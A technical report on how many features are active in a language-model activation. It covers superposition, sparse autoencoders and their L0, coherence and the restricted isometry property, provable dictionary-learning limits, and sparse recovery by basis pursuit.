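# How Many Features Are Active in a Language-Model Activation?

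## What it means for a feature to be active in an activation

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, which its layers revise in turn to predict what comes next. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, commonly treat that list as a sum. Each term of the sum is a fixed direction that stands for some property of the text, such as its language or its subject. A model may have millions of these directions, but only a few should contribute to any one token's list, and nobody knows how many. The number matters to anyone trying to discover the directions, because the mathematics for finding them works only when few enough are active at once.

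### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that pass information through one shared vector per token, the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer applies a linear map to the vector, computes something from the result and adds its output back to the vector, so the residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation is this vector for one token at one layer. It has d entries, with d in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones.

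Features lie along directions in the residual stream that need not line up with its axes, so we can't count the active features by counting an activation's nonzero entries. The axes are arbitrary. If we rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the entries would change but the model would behave exactly as before.

The residual stream also has few dimensions for what passes through it. A single MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that contains neurons) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

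### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents properties of its input as directions in this space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions whose properties are present, each multiplied by a strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, illustrate it with the token "Canada", whose activation might combine directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". With strengths invented for the illustration:

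x = 5·a(country) + 3·a(North America) + 1·a(starts with C) + 2·a(noun)

Four features are active here, and every other feature, such as "French poetry", has strength zero. A real activation presumably has more terms. Only the last step is linear. The network may compute the strengths from the text in a very complicated way, but it combines them into an activation by addition.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that networks represent more than d features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which they call superposition. They trained very small networks to fit, for example, five features into two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when features were common, but kept more of them, with overlapping directions,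 when they were rare. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with ε²d if overlaps up to some fixed size ε are allowed.

Superposition causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active together, so the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this as a chain of inequalities, with active features far fewer than neurons and neurons far fewer than features. The second inequality restates superposition, but the first is an assumption, and this report is about how large that gap is.

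### The model x = Az

In symbols, the hypothesis reads:

x = Az + noise

Here x is the activation and A is a d × m matrix whose columns a₁, a₂ and so on are the feature directions, scaled to length one. These columns form the dictionary, which is overcomplete when m is larger than d. The vector z lists the m feature strengths, and k is the number of nonzero strengths. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies this model without the noise term. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes the term and uses it for both noise and any structure that the features leave out.

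The count k is a property of z, and we cannot read it off x because infinitely many choices of z give the same activation when m exceeds d. If the directions span the space, some d of them can represent any vector exactly, even a random one, so a description that uses d features is not evidence that the model uses those features. To speak of "the" number of active features, we must either assume that the model has one particular z, which its layers computed and later layers use, or mean the number in the sparsest z that fits. These two choices of z are guaranteed to agree only when the features are sparse enough.

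It is also unclear what should count as one feature. In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned towards properties to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron, without committing to that definition. Some representations do not fit the assumption of one direction per feature. Shi and colleagues describe work in which the days of the week and the months lie on circles, each in a two-dimensional subspace. "Tuesday" could then count as one feature or two directions. The count also depends on the cut-off below which we treat a feature's strength as zero.

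### Sparse autoencoders and L0

Nobody can inspect A or z in a real language model, so researchers estimate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few pieces. Its encoder turns an activation into a list f of numbers called latents, and its decoder turns the latents back into an approximate activation x̂:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

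x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the latents to zero. The columns of W_dec are the learned dictionary, which one hopes resembles A, and f plays the part of z. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λS, where S is a penalty on dense latent vectors and λ is its weight. Many SAEs add a term to revive latents that have stopped firing. L0 is the average number of non-zero latents per token.

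The main types of SAE differ in how they arrive at their L0. Early SAEs use an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values, because the more natural penalty, a direct count of non-zero latents, gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The trainer chooses the penalty's weight, λ, and L0 results from training. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) point out in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* that the L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that should stay on, which harms the reconstruction.

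TopK SAEs have no such penalty. They keep the k largest latents for each token and set the others to zero, so L0 equals k whether the token is "Canada" or a comma. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* that there is no principled way to choose k. Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest latents across a batch of n tokens. This fixes the average L0 at k but lets some tokens use more latents than others. After training, BatchTopK keeps the latents above a single threshold instead of comparing them across the batch.

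In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold and outputs zero below it. The penalty counts the non-zero latents, and training uses an approximate gradient to handle the jump at the threshold. The trainer still controls L0 only through the penalty weight λ. Bussmann and colleagues tuned λ to 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 to match averages of 16, 32 and 64 non-zero latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

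In all of these designs, a person sets L0, either directly or through λ, so an SAE with an L0 of 64 is not evidence that 64 features are active.

### L0 and the true L0

We want to know the average number of the model's own features that are active per token, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the true L0. They define it for toy models, where the experimenter chooses A and generates z, and so knows the answer. Their smallest toy model has five features that each fire 40% of the time, so its true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2. For a language model, the true L0 is an assumed quantity that exists only to the extent that x = Az holds for a definite underlying z.

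L0 can differ from the true L0 in either direction even when the SAE reconstructs activations well. If an SAE spreads one feature over several latents that fire together, its L0 overstates the count. Representing a combination of two properties with one latent is sparser than using two latents that fire together, as Shi and colleagues note, so the pressure towards sparsity may lead the SAE to learn the combination, and L0 then understates the count. The size of an SAE's dictionary is no better a guide to m, since the trainer chooses that too.

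### One token, the average and the maximum

L0 is an average over tokens, so it can differ widely from k in the model above, which is the count for one token. Bussmann and colleagues plotted how many latents a BatchTopK SAE used on each token. The counts ranged from one to more than 80, although training had fixed the average. Many of the lowest counts came from the start-of-text token, whose activation contains little information.

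The results of Garg and colleagues hold for every z with at most k non-zero entries, so k is the maximum number of active features over all the inputs one wants to cover. Like most theorems about recovering features, these results don't concern the average count or the count for a typical token. Other theorems assume the set of active features is random, for example that each feature fires independently with some small probability p. The average count is then m × p, and the guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of that set.

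How much the difference between the average and maximum counts matters depends on how features fire together. Suppose a model has 100,000 features, each of which fires independently on one token in a thousand. The average count is 100, the standard deviation is about 10, and only a couple of tokens in a million reach 150, so the average would be a reasonable substitute for the maximum. Features in real text probably don't fire independently, since a passage of legal prose or computer code should activate many related features together. Without independence, the average gives only the weak guarantee that at most one token in ten can have ten or more times the average count. Comparing an SAE's L0 with a theorem's k therefore requires an assumption about how much the count varies across tokens.

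### Overlap between directions

Whether one can recover z from x, or A from many samples of x, depends on how much the columns of A overlap as well as on k. The simplest measure is the coherence, the largest overlap between any two different columns:

μ = max over i ≠ j of |aᵢ · aⱼ|

For columns of length one, coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two different columns. Lee and colleagues call this quantity quasi-orthogonality. Take two directions of length one in the plane, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their coherence is 0.6. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Projecting it onto a₂ gives 0.6, even though the second feature is inactive. If both features are active with strength 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8), and each projection gives 1.6 instead of 1.

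Interference adds up over the active features. If k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, the total interference can reach kμ in the worst case. At a coherence μ of 0.05, four active features can disturb a reading by at most 0.2, but forty can disturb it by 2, which is twice the maximum strength of a feature. The worst case requires all the overlaps to be as large as possible and their contributions to have the same sign. If the signs were random, the total interference from forty such overlaps would typically be about 0.3.

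Coherence looks at columns in pairs. The restricted isometry property (RIP) concerns whole groups of k columns, and requires A to roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. For some δ well below 1, and for every z with at most k non-zero entries, it demands that:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

In the example above, z = (1, 1) has squared length 2 and its activation has squared length 3.2, which is 1.6 times as much. For z = (1, −1), the activation has squared length 0.8, which is 0.4 times as much. The smallest δ that works is therefore 0.6, which equals the coherence. The two are always equal when k = 2.

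Larger groups can behave differently. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three directions in a plane at 120° to one another. Each pair overlaps by only 0.5 in absolute value, less than in the previous example. If only one feature is active at a time (k = 1) and strengths are never negative, one can recover its strength exactly by projecting the activation onto each direction and discarding the negative results. But if all three are active with equal strength (k = 3), the directions cancel and the activation is zero. This is identical to the activation of a token with no active features, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

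A dictionary's coherence is easy to compute. Checking the RIP for a large matrix is computationally intractable in general, though many kinds of random matrix have the property with overwhelming probability. Extending this result to a trained model's dictionary requires assuming that the dictionary resembles a random matrix in this respect.

### Why the count matters

Proofs that an algorithm can find an unknown dictionary require k to be below some bound, which is near √d in some results and near d in others, up to logarithmic factors. These bounds are far apart in a model with thousands of dimensions. If the true count is below both, we have reason to hope that dictionary learning can work in principle. If it is between them, that hope depends on the results with the higher bound and on their assumptions about A and z.

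The count also bears on how to train an SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue against treating L0 as a free choice between a sparser description and a more accurate one, which is how plots of reconstruction error against L0 can make it look. In their toy model of five features, the first feature tended to fire along with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2, the true value, learned all five directions. They then started a second SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature. The five directions were orthogonal in a twenty-dimensional space, so the failure came from setting L0 slightly below the true count, not from superposition.

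## How many active features dictionary-learning algorithms can provably handle

Someone training an SAE has a large set of activations but knows neither the feature directions A nor each activation's feature strengths z. Finding both is called dictionary learning, or sparse coding. Olshausen and Field posed the problem for image patches in the 1990s, and since 2012 theorists have proved that several algorithms recover A when k is small enough. The upper limit on k ranges from roughly the ninth root of d to a constant fraction of d, depending on the algorithm and its assumptions.

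### What an algorithm has to find

The data are N activations, each equal to Az for its own z with at most k non-zero entries. They can't determine A completely, because they stay the same if we swap two columns of A and the matching entries of every z, or flip the signs of a column and its matching entries. The theorems therefore count A as found if every true direction has a learned direction within some small distance ε of it, up to sign.

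Finding either A or z would be manageable if the other were known. If A were known, finding z would be the sparse recovery problem of the next section, and if every z were known, ordinary least squares would give A. The standard heuristic, alternating minimization, starts with a guess at A, uses it to estimate every z, re-estimates A from those, and repeats. SAE training is similar, in that the encoder estimates z and a gradient step then adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014) acknowledge in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* that the heuristic often works in practice. It is hard to analyse because a bad first guess at A leads to bad estimates of z, which can make the next guess at A no better.

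For some data sets, no algorithm can recover the features. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, give the example of two features that always fire together, each with an independent Gaussian strength. Rotating the pair of directions within the plane they span doesn't change the distribution of activations, so we cannot identify the right pair from the data. Every theorem therefore assumes something about which features fire together, and most assume that the set of active features is close to random.

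### Alternating minimization from a good start

The smallest permitted k comes from an early analysis of the heuristic. Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, studied a version that estimates z by minimizing its L1 norm, sets the small entries to zero, and then fits A by least squares. They assume that A has the restricted isometry property for vectors with 2k non-zero entries, and that each active set is a uniformly random choice of k features. If every starting direction is within 1/(2592k²) of the truth, each round multiplies the bound on the error by

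25,050 · μ₁ · k³ / √d

where μ₁ is a constant, always at least 1, that limits how far A can stretch a vector. The error shrinks only if k³ is well below √d, so k can grow only as fast as d^(1/6). To get a sufficiently accurate start from their own clustering method, they need k to be below about d^(1/9).

The proof needs the factor above to be less than 1/2, and its constants are so large that this requires d to exceed 2.5 billion even when k is 1. Theorems of this kind describe how the permitted k grows with d, but they don't directly give a limit for a model of a given size.

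### Where the square root comes from

To start from nothing, an algorithm can look for activations that share a feature before it knows any of the directions. Take two activations x and x′ with active sets S and S′. Their inner product is

x · x′ = Σ zᵢ z′ⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ), summed over i in S and j in S′

Suppose every non-zero strength is 1 or −1. If the activations share one feature, the term that pairs it with itself contributes 1 or −1. The other roughly k² terms are interference, and each is at most the coherence μ in size. For random directions, μ is about 1/√d up to a logarithmic factor, and no dictionary with m ≥ 2d can have a coherence much lower than that.

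In the worst case the interference adds up to k²μ, or about k²/√d. We can still see the shared feature if this is below 1/2, which requires k to be below about d^(1/4). Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013) prove recovery up to this level in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*. Their algorithm links activations whose inner product is large, searches for groups in which nearly all pairs are linked, and estimates one feature from each group as the direction in which the group varies most. The estimates have a constant error that more data does not remove. If all strengths are 1 or −1, a further step makes the estimates exact, but only for somewhat smaller k.

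Arora, Ge and Moitra raised the limit by using the signs of the feature strengths. If strengths are as likely to be negative as positive, most of the interference cancels, and k² terms of size μ add up to only about kμ, or k/√d. This is below 1/2 when k is less than about √d/2. With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.01, the interference is typically 0.2 when k is 20, 1 when k is 100 (as large as the signal from a shared feature), and 10 when k is 1,000. The theorem has an extra factor of log d because the test must work for every pair of activations, not only a typical one.

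A second difficulty appears as k grows. Two random active sets have k²/m features in common on average, so once k is above √m, almost every pair of activations shares a feature, and knowing that a pair does is no longer informative. Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014), in *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning*, describe this as the fundamental limitation of the early methods. A very overcomplete dictionary has a larger m, so this difficulty starts at a larger k, but the interference between directions remains because it depends on d.

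The full condition in Arora, Ge and Moitra's theorem reflects both difficulties:

k ≤ c · min( 1/(μ log d), m^(1/2−η) )

for any fixed η > 0 and a small constant c that depends on it. The algorithm links two activations when their inner product exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. A link shows that they share some feature but not which one. To find out whether three activations share the same feature, the algorithm counts how many others link to all three. If they do share one, a new activation links to all three with probability at least k/2m. Otherwise this is much rarer, provided that k is below about m^(2/5), and stronger assumptions on how features combine bring the exponent up towards 1/2. The algorithm can then collect all the activations that contain a given feature, flip signs so that the feature is always positive, and average them. The other features cancel, leaving the direction of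 the shared one. The running time is about N²d, with N polynomial in m and k.

### Other methods that stop at √d

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gave the first efficient algorithm with a proof, which used a different method but had the same limit. The paper considers the case m = d with A invertible, so there is no superposition, and assumes that each feature is active independently with probability k/d. If the activations are the columns of a matrix X, then X = AZ, where each row of Z contains the strengths of one feature across all the activations. Because A is invertible, every row of Z is a weighted sum of the rows of X.

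Spielman and colleagues proved that the rows of Z are the sparsest such sums. The result holds with high probability from about d log d activations, for k up to a constant fraction of d. A sum that mixes two features has more non-zero entries than a sum that isolates one, because it is non-zero wherever either feature fires, apart from rare cancellations. The data therefore determine A even when k is far above √d.

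Searching for the sparsest sum directly is intractable, so the algorithm minimizes the sum of absolute values instead, which is a linear program:

minimize ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to wᵀr = 1

The vector r is either one activation or the sum of two, and the constraint rules out the useless answer w = 0. When r is the sum of two activations and there are about d² log² d activations in all, the method finds every feature if k ≤ c√d.

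The linear program fails for larger k because a wrong answer then has a lower objective value than the right one. The right answer isolates one of the features active in r. That feature is active in a fraction k/d of the N activations, so the objective is about Nk/d, ignoring logarithms. A wrong answer spreads the weight evenly over all k features active in r, at about 1/k each. A typical activation contains k²/d of those features with random signs, so it adds about √(k²/d)/k = 1/√d to the objective, for a total of about N/√d. This is lower than Nk/d once k exceeds √d. Spielman and colleagues made the argument rigorous and showed that the linear program almost always fails when k is above a constant times √(d log d).

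The failure is specific to this program. Spielman and colleagues also simulated a variant that removes each feature from the search after finding it, with d between 10 and 60 and k between 1 and 10. It solved almost every case except those with d = 10 and k of 6 or more. At d = 20, the square root of d is only about 4.5, and k went up to 10. However, we can infer little from dimensions this small about how the variant would scale.

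Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, returned to alternating minimization and raised its limit on k to roughly √d. They allow k ≤ c/(μ log d), with m at most a constant times d. If every z were known, the reconstruction error would be a convex function of A with its only minimum at the true dictionary. Although z is unknown, they show that the updates still point roughly towards that minimum when the starting directions are within about 1/log d of the truth. They give a procedure for finding such a start, which is much easier than meeting the 1/k² requirement of the earlier analysis. In the simplest version the error then shrinks geometrically until it reaches about √(k/d), and a refined version makes the remaining error negligible. Each step takes time proportional to mdN.

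They also remark that in practice alternating minimization does not appear to work much beyond this bound. This remark is more relevant to SAEs than most of the theorems are, because SAE training also reduces the reconstruction error by descent, using a guess at z that takes little compute.

### Guarantees beyond the square root

Comparing two activations is a noisy test because each contains k features. Checking a candidate direction against one activation is less noisy. The inner product of a true direction aᵢ with an activation is zᵢ plus interference from at most k other features, and this interference is about √k · μ, or √(k/d). With d = 10,000, it is 0.1 when k is 100 and 0.3 when k is 1,000, whereas comparing two activations gives interference of 1 and 10. We can therefore recognize a true direction until k is close to d, and the hard part is finding candidates to check.

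Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, built an algorithm on this distinction. They test a candidate direction by examining the histogram of its inner products with many activations. If the candidate is a true direction and the strengths are ±1, the inner products cluster near 0, 1 and −1. The test works for k up to d divided by a power of log d, but they generate candidates from weighted averages of the activations, which limits the whole algorithm to k of about d^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and reaches any desired accuracy. It assumes random active sets and a dictionary with low coherence and the restricted isometry property.

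Barak and colleagues came closer to d by looking for directions in which the data are spiky. Along a typical direction u, the inner product u · x is a sum of many small contributions. Along a true feature direction, it is small on most activations and large on the few where the feature fires. Averaging (u · x)^q over the activations, for a large even power q, magnifies the difference. After rescaling, the average is close to

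Σ (aᵢ · u)^q, summed over all m features

which is at least 1 when u is a true direction and only about m/d^(q/2) for a typical u. The error in this approximation can be much larger than m/d^(q/2), so an algorithm that climbed from a random starting point could stop at a false peak. Barak and colleagues used the sum-of-squares method instead, which replaces the search over directions by a large semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that has no false peaks.

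For a dictionary with m at most a constant times d, the algorithm of Barak and colleagues handles k up to d^(1−δ) in polynomial time, for any fixed δ > 0. It handles k up to a small constant fraction of d in quasipolynomial time, about d^(log d), which grows faster than any fixed power of d but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm needs no bound on coherence, but the exponent in its running time grows as the error ε shrinks. Arora and colleagues (2015) objected that most applications need ε of about 1/k, for which the running time becomes exponential. Barak and colleagues had already argued that a rough answer is useful, since we can use it to tell whether a feature is on in most activations, and that a local method could start from it and improve it.

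Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, credit Ma, Shi and Steurer's *Polynomial-time Tensor Decompositions with Sum-of-Squares* (2016) with reducing the running time of the sum-of-squares approach to polynomial when the target error is constant. The approach still takes more than polynomial time if the error must shrink, even as slowly as 1/log d. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan report that it can handle up to m divided by a power of log m active features, but only for dictionaries that are overcomplete by a constant factor.

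The method of Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues handles k as large as d divided by a power of log d by examining individual entries of the activations. They assume that features fire independently, that every feature direction has many large entries, and that two directions share few large entries. A small set of entries can then identify a feature, because their sum rises noticeably when the feature is active. The algorithm tries every set of the right size, which takes about d^(log² d) steps. The assumptions suit the residual stream less well than they suit images, where each entry is a pixel and a feature affects only some of the pixels. The residual stream's axes are arbitrary, and most choices of axes would spread every direction over all the entries.

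For complete dictionaries, where m = d, Sun, Qu and Wright gave a polynomial-time method that allows k to be a constant fraction of d. Novikov and White note that its guarantee requires many more than d⁸ activations, where d⁸ is 10²⁴ for d = 1,000.

### How SPORADIC gets past the square root

Novikov and White's algorithm, SPORADIC (Spectral Oracle Dictionary Learning), handles overcomplete dictionaries with k close to d in polynomial time, and its error goes to zero as the number of activations grows. It uses the same inner products as the clustering methods, but averages over many of them.

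Fix one activation xⱼ and compare it with all the others. With d = 10,000 and k = 1,000, the squared inner product of xⱼ with an activation that shares none of its features averages k²/d = 100. Each shared feature adds about 1. This is far too little to notice in a single comparison, but over enough activations the average reveals it. The algorithm uses the squared inner products as weights in a covariance matrix:

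Σⱼ = (1/N) Σ (xⱼ · xᵢ)² xᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over i

Activations that share features with xⱼ get slightly more weight, so Σⱼ has slightly more variance in the directions of those features than the ordinary covariance matrix does. When k is well above √d, the ordinary covariance dominates Σⱼ. It is easy to estimate from the data, so the algorithm subtracts its contribution. The remainder is close to the sum of aᵢaᵢᵀ over the features active in xⱼ, plus a term along a direction close to xⱼ. This extra term does no harm because xⱼ lies in the span of its features. The k leading eigenvectors of the remainder span nearly the same subspace as the k active features.

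This gives the subspace for each activation but not the individual directions inside it. To separate them, the algorithm intersects the subspaces of several activations. If m is 20,000 and k is 1,000, two activations share 50 features on average, three share 2.5 and four share 0.125. Most groups of four share no feature, but some share exactly one, and their subspaces meet in a single line, which is that feature's direction. The algorithm can find every feature this way from about m log² m activations, divided into such groups.

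The error in the resulting directions shrinks only like a power of 1/log d, but this is accurate enough to determine which features are active in which activations, by checking how much of each direction lies in each subspace. The algorithm then re-estimates every direction, which brings the error below 1/√k, low enough to determine the signs of the strengths as well. Averaging the sign-corrected activations then gives an error of about √(m log d / N).

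The theorem permits

k = d / (log d)^(6+2η), with m = d (log d)^(2+γ)

for constants 0 < γ < η. It assumes uniformly random active sets, strengths with independent symmetric signs, and a dictionary that has the restricted isometry property, low coherence and directions spread evenly through the space. Randomly chosen directions meet these conditions. The number of activations needed is about d⁴ when k is near d, which makes the running time about d¹⁰, though the requirement falls to about d activations when k is near √d.

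One of the error terms is proportional to mk/d², so if the dictionary is ten times larger, the largest permitted k is ten times smaller. If we take d/(log d)⁶ literally, with natural logarithms and no constant in front, it is less than 1 at d = 10,000 and overtakes √d only when d is around 10²⁰. SPORADIC shows that the permitted k can grow almost as fast as d, but its proof does not guarantee more than √d at the dimensions of existing models.

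### When features do not fire at random

Related features in real text probably tend to fire together, which would violate the assumptions behind all the near-linear results. Barak and colleagues use one of the weaker conditions. For features that are equally frequent and equally strong, it requires that when one fires, any other given feature fires with probability at most τ, where τ is roughly k/m. A feature for legal prose and a feature for contracts would presumably violate this condition unless we made τ much larger, which would make the algorithm slower.

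Barak and colleagues require products such as zᵢzⱼ to average to zero, and most of the other proofs rely on similar cancellations, but an SAE usually treats strengths as non-negative. Both they and Novikov and White point out that we can subtract one activation from another, which gives symmetric strengths and at most 2k active features. Each feature's strength then averages to zero. But if two features tend to fire together, they tend to have the same sign after the subtraction, so their product still does not average to zero.

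Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan gave a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers A even when only a small fraction β of the activations have random active sets. An adversary chooses the other active sets, and the algorithm does not know which ones are random. It works for k up to about √d, provided that A has low coherence and the strengths are symmetric. The permitted k does not depend on β, although a smaller β requires more data.

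They also studied when the activations are enough to identify A, ignoring running time. Suppose that every group of three features occurs together in at least a small fraction of the activations, and that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property. Then a polynomial number of activations is enough to identify A for k up to d divided by a power of log d, even if the active sets are otherwise arbitrary. Their proof applies the histogram test to a fine grid of all possible directions, which can take exponential time. They left open whether an efficient algorithm could reach near-linear k under these conditions. It is not enough to require only that every pair of features occurs together, because they constructed an example of this kind in which two different dictionaries fit the activations.

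### Proofs about sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers don't run any of these algorithms. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) describe their result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* as the first recovery guarantee for a method of training SAEs. They model the data as x = Az, where the strengths z are k-sparse and non-negative, and m can be as large as any fixed power of d. Because the strengths are non-negative, this model matches SAEs more closely than the symmetric models above.

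Chen and colleagues' method, bias adaptation, adjusts the encoder's bias terms during training so that each latent fires rarely but doesn't stop firing altogether. A latent fires when its match with the activation, plus its bias, is large enough, so lowering the bias makes it fire less often. They prove that a simplified version of the method recovers all the features under further conditions on the data. They also trained a practical variant on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The proof does not cover L1 or TopK training, so it doesn't establish how large a k those methods can handle.

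Even if two SAE training runs learned the same dictionary, they could disagree about which features are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that for some dictionaries, given any continuous k-sparse encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different latents on some of them. They show that this ambiguity nearly disappears if the dictionary satisfies a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, which covers only combinations of latents that occur in the data. Researchers can measure this weaker form on a trained SAE, unlike the full property. The condition concerns agreement between separate runs, and the latents they agree on need not be the model's own features.

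### Whether √d is a limit of the problem

The √d limit applies to certain methods. Spielman and colleagues showed that the data determine a complete dictionary when k is a constant fraction of d, and Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan showed the same for overcomplete dictionaries, up to logarithmic factors. Efficient algorithms can also handle k above √d, at least asymptotically. The one proof of failure discussed earlier, for k beyond √(d log d), applies to a particular linear program.

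These results don't guarantee that SAEs work when k is between √d and d. The efficient algorithms for that range rely on active sets that are close to random. When the active sets are mostly arbitrary, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's polynomial-time guarantee holds only up to about √d. SAEs also don't use weighted covariance matrices or sum-of-squares programs. They resemble alternating minimization, which is proven to work only for k up to about √d.

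In the table, c is a constant that differs from row to row, and δ, η and γ are fixed positive numbers. Polylog stands for some power of the logarithm.

| Work | Permitted k | Dictionary | Active sets and strengths | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, alternating minimization | d^(1/9), or d^(1/6) from a good start | low coherence, or RIP from a good start | uniformly random sets | polynomial |
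| Agarwal and colleagues, clustering | d^(1/4) | low coherence | random sets, zero-mean strengths | polynomial, constant error |
| Spielman and colleagues | c√d | m = d, invertible | independent firing, symmetric strengths | polynomial |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | c·min(1/(μ log d), m^(1/2−η)) | low coherence | nearly independent in small groups, zero-mean strengths | about N²d |
| Arora and colleagues (2015) | c/(μ log d) | low coherence, m ≤ c·d | nearly independent in pairs, zero-mean strengths | mdN per step, after a start that takes md²N |
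| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, mostly arbitrary sets | √d/polylog | low coherence | a small fraction of random sets, symmetric strengths | polynomial |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, random sets | d^(2/3)/polylog | low coherence and RIP | random sets, symmetric strengths | polynomial |
| Barak and colleagues | d^(1−δ) | m ≤ c·d | limited firing together, symmetric strengths | polynomial, constant error |
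| Barak and colleagues, denser case | c·d | m ≤ c·d | limited firing together, symmetric strengths | d^O(log d), constant error |
| Ma, Shi and Steurer | m/polylog | m ≤ c·d | similar to Barak and colleagues | polynomial, constant error |
| Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues | d/polylog | many large entries per direction, few in common | independent firing | d^O(log² d) |
| Novikov and White | d/(log d)^(6+2η) | RIP, low coherence, m = d(log d)^(2+γ) | uniformly random sets, symmetric strengths | about d¹⁰ |
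| Sun, Qu and Wright | c·d | m = d, invertible | independent firing, Gaussian strengths | polynomial, with more than d⁸ activations |

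## How many active features a vector can hold and give back when the directions are known

If we know the dictionary A but not the feature strengths z, we can ask whether an activation x = Az contains enough information to determine z and, if so, what kind of computation can recover it. The second question applies to the model as well as the researcher, because later layers have to use the features that earlier layers wrote, and a single layer can compute only certain functions of x. The largest number of active features k that can be recovered ranges from roughly √d to d/2, where d is the dimension of the activation. It depends on the decoder and on whether the decoder must succeed for every possible set of active features or only for most of them.

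### When an activation determines its features

If two different vectors with at most k non-zero entries give the same activation, their difference w has at most 2k non-zero entries and satisfies Aw = 0. An activation therefore determines z if and only if every group of 2k feature directions is linearly independent. At most d directions can be independent, so k cannot exceed d/2. Random directions reach this limit, because any d of them are independent with probability one. With random directions and d = 1,024, an activation determines up to 512 active features, even if the dictionary has millions.

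This limit has little practical use. Finding z could mean trying every set of k features, and some groups of 1,024 directions would be so close to dependent that a tiny error in x would change the answer completely. It is also hard to check that every group in a given dictionary is independent. The coherence μ, the largest overlap between two directions, gives a condition that is easy to check. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that x determines z whenever

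k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

The proof is short. Let wᵢ be the largest entry of w in absolute value. Since Aw = 0, projecting it onto aᵢ gives

0 = wᵢ + Σ wⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ), summed over j ≠ i

The sum has at most 2k − 1 non-zero terms, each of magnitude at most μ|wᵢ|, so it can cancel wᵢ only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1, which the condition on k rules out.

Practical algorithms also find z under this condition. Tropp's *Greed is Good* analyses two of them. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the direction that best matches x, subtracts the best fit using the directions picked so far, and repeats. Basis pursuit, described in the next part, solves for all the strengths at once. Tropp also introduced the cumulative coherence, the largest total overlap between one direction and any k others. This measure gives a better limit than μ when only a few pairs of directions overlap strongly.

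The coherence condition permits very few active features. For 16,384 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the coherence is about 0.18, which allows k = 3. Even the best possible arrangement of that many directions has a coherence of at least 0.03, which allows k = 17. In general, the condition permits at most about √d features once m is at least 2d. Morgenshtern (2019) calls this the square-root bottleneck in the lecture notes *Compressed Sensing*. Shi and colleagues point out that it limits what proofs based on coherence can certify, and that proofs based on other properties of the dictionary can certify much larger k.

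### Decoding by basis pursuit

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a sparse vector from few linear measurements. Its central result, which Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho established around 2006, is that some dictionaries with

d = O(k log(m/k))

allow basis pursuit to recover every z with at most k non-zero entries exactly. Basis pursuit looks for the strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduce the activation:

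minimize ‖z′‖₁ subject to Az′ = x

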